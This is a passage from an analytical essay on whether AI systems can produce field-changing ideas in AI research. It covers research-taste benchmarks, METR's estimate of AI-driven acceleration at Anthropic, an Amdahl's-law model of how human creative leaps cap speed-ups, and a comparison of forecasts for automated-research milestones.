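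An automated search from the same period shows what dropping the assumption added. In late 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used reinforcement learning to design a better replacement for the LSTM's inner workings, and found one that predicted text better than the standard version. But they had defined the search so that every candidate read one word at a time, so it couldn't have produced a transformer however long it ran. Today's language-model agents write their own code, so they can remove the part that reads in order, although they may rarely try. The evolutionary coding systems that Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues studied mostly adjusted numbers.

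Inventing the transformer didn't require any identifiable bodily experience. One of the main reasons for the design was that LSTMs made poor use of chips that do many calculations at once. The inventors tested many variations, and the smaller of their two main models took 12 hours to train on eight chips. Running experiments like these and seeing the results is interactive experience, and an agent could get the same kind now. But it took professional experience to know that speed on parallel chips was worth pursuing when most of the field was improving LSTMs.

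The next large idea may be harder to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose gains grow with scale may look modest in a small experiment, or even worse than the method it replaces. It then takes research taste to use a lot of computing power on an unimpressive result, or to measure how the gain changes across several scales and trust the trend.

### Judging with results and without them

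*TastyBench* divides research taste into strategic taste (choosing the problem) and tactical taste (designing experiments and interpreting results). Two tests from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how much taste AI systems have, mostly because they measure different parts of it.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured tactical taste by giving models eight new, open-ended problems from AI research. The model being tested designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code, so models gained no advantage from being better at programming. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each.

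They define taste as efficiency. A researcher who reaches the expert's score with half the experimental computing has twice the taste. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, so it would typically need about 17 hours to match an expert who used all 40. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. With only eight problems, the uncertainty is large (the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37), but even the low end is slightly better than the best experts.

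This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Models now reach good results much faster, but their best final scores have kept improving at about the old rate. The extra speed would help a research programme most if it needed many ordinary improvements, and less if it needed an idea that none of the experiments led towards.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to strategic taste. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them on a five-point scale. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was confident and had scored one at least two points higher than the other. A model had to predict which one the researcher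 preferred.

Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. The others included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. So this kind of judgment hasn't obviously improved with general ability.

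The models failed partly because they often focused on how well each proposal answered its question, which the instructions told them not to do. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it got only about four right of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. Guessing would get about nine right, so the model was probably applying a consistent standard that the researchers didn't share. Removing the question from those 18 pairs raised models' scores by 17 percentage points.

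The human standard is also unreliable. Researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and filtering. Their labels are opinions about experiments that nobody had run, and Si and colleagues' execution study showed how poorly such opinions can hold up. If a model disagreed with the researchers and was right, *TASTE* would still have marked it wrong.

The two results are therefore consistent. In *TasteVal*, a person chose the problem, the model could try things, and a score showed whether it had succeeded. In *TASTE*, the model had to judge untested proposals in one go, using only what it had learned from reading. A possible explanation is that models do well when they can get interactive experience and badly when they have to match professional judgment without it. This isn't proven, because the tests also covered different subjects and used different models.

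AI safety research often has no score like the one in *TasteVal*. Baig and colleagues point out that this research can involve forecasting the risks of future systems, and nobody can check such forecasts yet. Researchers also have to identify a failure before they can measure it, and the worst failures may be ones nobody has thought to measure.

### How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

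The evaluation group METR tried to answer this by sending staff to Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 people and examined data on benchmarks, computing and how employees used AI. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

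Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give a figure between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is now roughly twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

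METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed roughly 0.8, and the pace without it would be about 1.2. METR is confident that faster growth in computing wasn't the cause. Most of the other evidence for the 80% estimate isn't public, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

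The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different explanation. The index began rising about twice as fast in 2024. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. According to nostalgebraist, the 2024 acceleration occurred only at OpenAI. Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may just have benefited from the same method later. If so, a human idea caused much of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI.

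METR accepts that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the data and found that it fit a sudden jump when Anthropic moved to its larger Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.63 times as fast as before. If so, AI could still have helped, but by less than a simple doubling suggests.

None of these accounts requires an AI system to have invented a new paradigm. Reasoning models were arguably a paradigm change, but people introduced them by combining language models with reinforcement learning. METR reports that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". Anthropic also redacted estimates of its algorithmic progress, so outsiders can't rule out that it is keeping a new idea secret.

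OpenAI's data show an even sharper break. In November the company published the loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave each correct token, so a fall of 0.156 means that this probability rose by about 17% on average.

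This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. So the shift to reasoning models barely shows in the loss. But the fall in loss since February hasn't produced a similar break in the capability indexes either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports one hypothesis from METR, that models differ in how well they use a long answer to work towards a solution.

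The loss data also can't show who had the ideas. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers what may be the simplest explanation, one that requires neither much help from AI nor a new paradigm. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its first stage of training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Fixing the problem would have let OpenAI use a backlog of ordinary human improvements, along with computing power it hadn't been able to use. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing.

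### Know-how that nobody wrote down

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded using published descriptions alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Those people knew things that had never seemed worth writing down, and other things they weren't aware of knowing.

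AI research has know-how of this kind too. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with one standard training method when the method processed more than 128 examples at a time. Many researchers had believed that this method was inherently worse for transformers, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with better settings. A new researcher who tried the method with poor settings would have drawn the wrong conclusion from a sound experiment, and papers rarely list all the settings that failed.

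An AI company can store every version of its code, every training run and every discussion of why somebody stopped a run early. That is far more than a biology laboratory usually records, and an AI agent can read it all. But these logs leave out the experiments that nobody ran because an experienced person thought they were hopeless, and often that person's reasons for thinking so.

An agent can record smaller lessons in its notes, as a careful new employee would, such as that a certain setting makes the loss jump. But it has to recognise which lessons will matter later. In DiscoverPhysics, strong models sometimes found the right explanation in their data and dismissed it. A model that did this would write the wrong lesson in its notes.

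Training on research tasks could build the judgment into the model. SnipVote's *Inherent, founded by DeepMind alumni, says its AI 'teammate' just outperformed Anthropic* (2026) describes Faraday, an agent that Inherent trained by reinforcement learning to decide which experiments were worth running. Faraday uses a fairly small 27-billion-parameter model but did better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at replicating published research. This suggests that a machine can gain some research taste through practice. But Inherent could reward success because replication has a known answer, which the choice of a new problem doesn't have.

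Practice is also scarcest where it would be most valuable. An agent can run thousands of small experiments, but a company may do only a few of its largest training runs in a year, and those are the ones that show whether an idea works at scale. Human researchers have had only the same few large runs to learn from. They try to compensate by fitting curves to small runs and extrapolating, which replaces some of the judgment with a calculation that an agent can do as well as anyone. But these extrapolations can be wrong. Kaplan's 2020 estimate was made this way, and no one published a correction for two years.

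## How much should this change forecasts of automated AI research?

If people still had to supply an occasional field-changing idea while AI systems did everything else in AI research, the delay would depend on how much research time those ideas take. A formula from computer engineering describes this relationship.

### A speed-up with a ceiling

Let $f$ be the share of research time that goes on leaps only people can make, and suppose AI does the rest $s$ times faster. The overall speed-up is then

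$$S = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1-f}{s} + f}$$

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. Suppose a project would take people 100 weeks, including 5 for leaps. If AI does the rest 20 times as fast, those 95 weeks of work take 4.75 weeks. The leaps still take 5 weeks, so the whole project takes 9.75 weeks, which is about 10.3 times as fast.

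| Share that needs people | AI 20 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster | Ceiling ($1/f$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.8 | 91 | 100 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The people's part takes as long as before however fast the AI becomes, so the speed-up can't exceed $1/f$. When $f$ is 30%, an AI that works 1,000 times faster than people is hardly more useful than one that works 20 times faster. Either way, the field would make about three years' progress every year. So a need for human leaps would limit research to a fixed multiple of its old pace, but it wouldn't make automation stall as long as people went on having them.

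Nobody has measured $f$. Gundlach and colleagues credited a single idea, the transformer, with 72% of the algorithmic progress they could explain. That figure isn't an estimate of $f$, which is a share of time, because an idea can take little work and still produce most of the gain.

Measured speed-ups give only an upper limit on $f$. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate from METR's report on Anthropic that AI has sped up progress there to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Since $S$ can't exceed $1/f$, a speed-up of 1.7 means that $f$ is at most about 59%, a limit consistent with almost everyone's view.

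### Where the formula is too simple

The formula assumes that people make leaps no faster with AI than without it. If AI makes them $h$ times faster, the last term becomes $f/h$. With $f$ at 30%, $s$ at 20 and $h$ at 2, the overall speed-up rises from 3.0 to 5.4. Faster leaps seem realistic, because most of the time a leap takes is spent waiting for someone to have the idea. A researcher who can test a hunch in an afternoon will test more of them, and faster experiments also turn up surprising results sooner. Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis may be an early example, since he supplied part of the guiding idea and Claude quickly took it much further.

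The formula also spreads leaps evenly over the work, but in practice they may come in bursts. Suppose a new idea takes two years to arrive and eight to explore, so that $f$ is 20%. If AI makes the exploration 20 times faster, the eight years shrink to about five months, and then the next idea takes another two years to arrive. Over the whole cycle, research goes about 4.2 times as fast. But anyone who measured it during those five months would find it going 20 times as fast, and might well conclude that people no longer mattered. The recent measurements of acceleration at AI companies cover little more than a year, so they can't rule out this pattern. If the field needs only one more leap, though, the two-year wait happens only once.

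Many attempts that each take little compute might substitute for a rare insight. Suppose one machine-written proposal in 10,000 contains a breakthrough idea. If a test using 10 chip-hours is enough to recognise it, testing 10,000 proposals takes 100,000 chip-hours, or one hour for a company with 100,000 chips. If recognising it requires a run of 100,000 chip-hours, the same search takes about 14 months on those chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, so the second case may be more relevant for the largest ideas.

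This suggests that computing power may run short before ideas do. Suppose researchers spend a share $c$ of their time waiting for experiments that AI can't hurry. The speed-up becomes

$$S = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1-f-c}{s} + f + c}$$

With $f$ at 5%, $c$ at 25% and $s$ at 20, the speedup is 3.0, the same as the first formula gives when $f$ is 30% and nobody waits for computers. An outsider who saw only that research had tripled its pace couldn't tell whether the company was short of ideas or chips. The two cases call for different forecasts because a company can buy more chips.

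Finally, $f$ can change. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two opposing trends. Each further improvement takes more research effort as ideas get harder to find, but each experiment yields more as AI systems get better at choosing and interpreting experiments. If the easy gains ran out and $f$ rose from 5% to 30%, the speed-up would fall from 10.3 to 3.3, even if the AI had meanwhile gone from 20 to 1,000 times faster than people. If machines learned to make some of the leaps themselves, $f$ would fall instead. For this reason, the 2025 model's simulations end very differently, with superintelligence following within months of full automation in some and the acceleration dying away until more computing power is available in others.

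### What forecasters mean by automated research

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company "would rather fire its human software engineers than forego AI usage for coding" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Under Lifland and colleagues' rough definition from November, AI reaches this milestone when a company would choose AI researchers working alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The last is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks".

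The November definition of SAR is easier to meet than it may look, because it compares AI working alone with people working alone. A company with a large backlog of unexplored ideas might prefer the AI because it would work through them quickly, even if no machine could ever make a creative leap. The company would notice the lack of such leaps only when the backlog ran out. The 2025 version was stricter because it required an AI to match the top human researcher's research taste. Someone who thinks machines can't change a field could therefore accept a 2027 date for SAR under the looser definition but reject it under the stricter one.

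Forecasters also use other milestones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, notes that a "timeline" may end when a system has certain abilities, when AI has taken over AI research, or when the physical world has changed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* uses full automation of AI research and development as its milestone. The forecasting group Sentinel, covered in Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), forecasts superhuman AI. Hassabis forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

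| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research and development | A bit under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 (previously 2031) |
| Hassabis | AGI | Two to three years from October 2026 |

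The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

These dates have moved a lot. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the group reported only slightly shorter timelines. Even Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, then gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In his version of the group's model, an acceleration as large as the one Lifland and colleagues inferred in November had less than a 4% chance.

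Some forecasts have also overestimated progress, though by less. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised that figure to about 75%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also expected too little, and mostly only the leaders of AI companies expected too much. This record is a reason to hesitate before moving a forecast later because of a general argument about what machines lack, though a good record on gradual progress is weak evidence of whether machines can change a field.

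### What the forecasts assume about new ideas

The AI Futures Project's model has no separate term for leaps and treats research taste, both strategic and tactical, as a single quantity. Lifland and colleagues' simplest method extends the recent trend in taste and gives July or September 2027 for SAR, depending on how they treat uncertainty. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of how much faster they work gives mid-2028. The group also ran its full model, kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, and got a median of February 2027. In a typical history from that set, AI systems already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026.

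All this is reasonable if the ability to change a framework improves along with ordinary taste. But taste itself is improving unevenly. Models have overtaken experts at running efficient experiments on a given problem, but remain poor at predicting which untested proposals experienced researchers will prefer. If such leaps depend mostly on judging untested proposals, a trend based mostly on experimental efficiency will give too early a date.

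Kokotajlo has considered the objection that current methods can't produce original thinking. In the 2025 discussion of the model he said he was "very unimpressed by the discourse around limitations of the current paradigm", because AI had overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. He made an exception for two limits, learning continually on the job and learning from little data. He thought it plausible that machines were only a few years from human level on both, but didn't know. Sutton thinks learning on the job will require a new architecture. They partly agree about what is missing, and disagree largely about how hard it will be to add. A forecaster who sides with Sutton should expect at least one more leap to be needed, but people could make that leap, and they have good reason to look for it.

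InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) reports Hassabis's view that AGI, unlike today's models, will have to think consistently and offer original ideas. His forecast of 2028 or 2029, given in 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), therefore already assumes that someone will solve both problems by then. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that he has become more confident during the year. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years and named computing power as the largest bottleneck, in June he said three to five years, and in October two to three. He mentions difficult problems but considers none insurmountable. He has an obvious interest in saying so because he leads a company that is building AGI, although Todd's comparison suggests that discounting such people heavily has been a mistake lately.

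Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the automation of AI research seriously but give no date for it. They see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks", and point out that most tests of research automation use tasks whose success is easy to check. They have begun testing whether agents can do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' first papers. In the formula, $s$ is very large for the checkable part of research and may be close to 1 for the rest. That difference wouldn't require people to have any mysterious faculty. But reviewers may reject a paper for many reasons, and most human papers that pass review contain no leap either, so these results are better evidence about ordinary research than about transformational novelty.

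Redwood Research makes a similar distinction. Its most confident predictions are about large programming tasks that are easy to check and "don't require that much novel ideation". Its probability of full automation by the end of 2028 has almost doubled from around 15%, but is still below 30%.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the blogger Karthik Tadepalli (2026) doubts that acceleration would soon lead to superintelligence. He argues that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research and doesn't show that an automated AI researcher would soon match experts in everything else. To do so, it might need data from other fields, which take time to collect. Although he doesn't put it that way, this is an argument about interactive experience, since a superhuman AI researcher can practise AI research inside a data centre but not medicine.

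He also thinks that AI has contributed less so far than Lifland and colleagues believe. One way to explain their estimate is that AI makes each of Anthropic's researchers seven times faster. Tadepalli calculates that the company would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. His figures fit a rule in which making everyone $s$ times faster is worth as much as having $s^2$ times as many people, since $1/7^2$ is about 2%. In a survey of OpenAI's researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the newest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that implies a speed-up of about 1.3. GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the speed-up from all AI help must be higher than 1.3, though it could still be far below 7.

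Tadepalli proposes that computing power for experiments explains much of the rest. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, computing power at twice the usual trend would make progress about 1.24 times as fast, with no change in what AI contributes. Companies have good reason to buy more computing power when their researchers become more productive. If this is right, the 1.7 figure is too high, and the forecasts that start from it are too early for reasons unrelated to creativity.

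### Today's research and the next paradigm

Forecasters need to estimate two dates. The first is when AI can do the research that AI companies now do, which is mostly improving known methods. The second is when AI first produces a new approach comparable to the transformer or to the shift from hand-written rules to networks that learn.

If known methods are good enough to reach TED-AI, the second date hardly affects when TED-AI arrives. Machines could get there by ordinary improvement, whether or not they then make leaps. If known methods aren't good enough, automation would bring a burst of progress followed by a wait, as in the cycle with the five-month sprint. People who forecast by extending a trend implicitly assume that known methods are good enough, while Sutton and some other sceptics assume they aren't. Neither side has decisive evidence, because nobody can know how far current methods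 go until someone has tried.

The wait needn't be long in either case. Human researchers would have far more results to think about than they do now, and AI could test their proposals within days. Even if sceptics are right about creative leaps, the whole research cycle, including the human part, could still go several times faster than it ever has.

### What to expect if experience matters

If creative leaps require bodily experience, the forecast date for automating today's AI research hardly changes, because none of its tasks involves a body. New paradigms, though, would have to come from people, or from systems trained with robots or in good simulations. There is little reason to think leaps in AI research require bodily experience, since the transformer came partly from thinking about what chips do well. The requirement would matter more for Hassabis's hope of using AGI to reach the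 next level of physics.

If creativity requires feelings, the obstacle would last longer, because engineers don't know how to build feelings or test for them. Then $f$ would stay above zero, and companies would keep a few human researchers indefinitely. But even a permanent $f$ of 5% allows a twentyfold speed-up.

If creative leaps require only interactive experience, AI research is among the first fields that machines should be able to transform, because its experiments are programs. The pace would depend on computing power and on whether a system can retain what it learns from months of its own trials. SAR could arrive well before TED-AI, since trials in medicine or materials science take longer. Forecasters who hold this view should move their dates for AI research earlier relative to their dates for science in general.

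A requirement for professional experience is the most plausible reason to expect a longer wait. $f$ would start fairly high, then fall as companies recorded more of what their researchers know and trained models on more research. Coding and routine experiments would be automated first. People would still choose the problems and decide which ideas to test in the year's few very large training runs. Their role in choosing those runs might shrink slowly, because AI systems can't practise on large runs any more often than people can. From outside, such a company would look almost fully automated, but a few dozen people would still decide its direction.

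If no kind of experience is necessary, $f$ is zero, but the speed-up still can't exceed fourfold when a quarter of the time is spent waiting for computers. The earliest dates then depend on whether better taste can make each experiment much more informative.

A forecaster can combine these cases by weighting them. Suppose someone would give a 50% chance of full automation by the end of 2028 if machines lacked no necessary experience, and gives a probability $r$ that they lack something nobody can supply by then. The forecast becomes

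$$P = 0.5 \times (1-r)$$

With $r$ at 5%, which seems generous to the arguments about bodies and feelings as applied to AI research, the forecast falls from 50% to 47.5%. With $r$ at 30%, which someone might reasonably choose for professional judgment, it falls to 35%. That 15-point drop is a real change, but the forecasters in the table already differ by more than that over matters such as computing power and how to read METR's report.

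### What would change a forecast

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests with better models. If expert reviewers began to accept the agents' papers, that would be good evidence that $f$ is falling. If reviewers kept rejecting papers from much stronger models, that would be evidence that ordinary progress isn't improving agents' open-ended work.

A change in AI design would be stronger evidence. The clearest case would be a new architecture or training method that an agent proposed without a person directing it to the problem, that gave a larger advantage at larger scale, and that other companies then adopted. One example would refute the view that machines can't do this at all, but it would take several to show that they can do it as often as people.

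Evidence about how well models judge untested ideas would come sooner. Researchers could have a model and a group of experienced people each rank a hundred proposals, then run all hundred and compare both rankings with the results. This would avoid the weakness of tests that score a model against opinions. If the model's ranking were clearly better, forecasters should lower their estimates of how long people's judgment will remain necessary.

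Companies' behaviour is also informative. If a company let AI decide how to use its largest training runs and kept up its pace, that would be stronger evidence than any survey of how productive its employees feel. If instead it automated nearly all its coding and experiments but competed harder than ever for a few senior researchers, that would suggest that their contribution had become the bottleneck, as the formula predicts when $f$ is small but not zero. Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals in public models, which is surprising if better internal AI gives a company a decisive lead.

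Some of the evidence that people are likely to cite should count for less. Another proof of a famous theorem using known concepts would confirm what the proofs of 2026 already established. Faster gains on benchmarks would raise estimates of $s$, but $s$ matters little once $f$ or computing power limits progress. If February 2027 passes without a SAR, that alone would not refute a forecast with a median of that month, because such a forecast leaves half the probability for later. If there is still no SAR by the end of 2027, that would be much harder to reconcile with most of the AI Futures Project's methods. Forecasters should then look at what caused the delay. If AI companies had agreed to slow down or had run short of chips, the delay would be almost no evidence about leaps. If they had plenty of computing power and automated researchers, and progress had slowed until a person thought of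 something new, that would be the best evidence so far for the sceptics' view.
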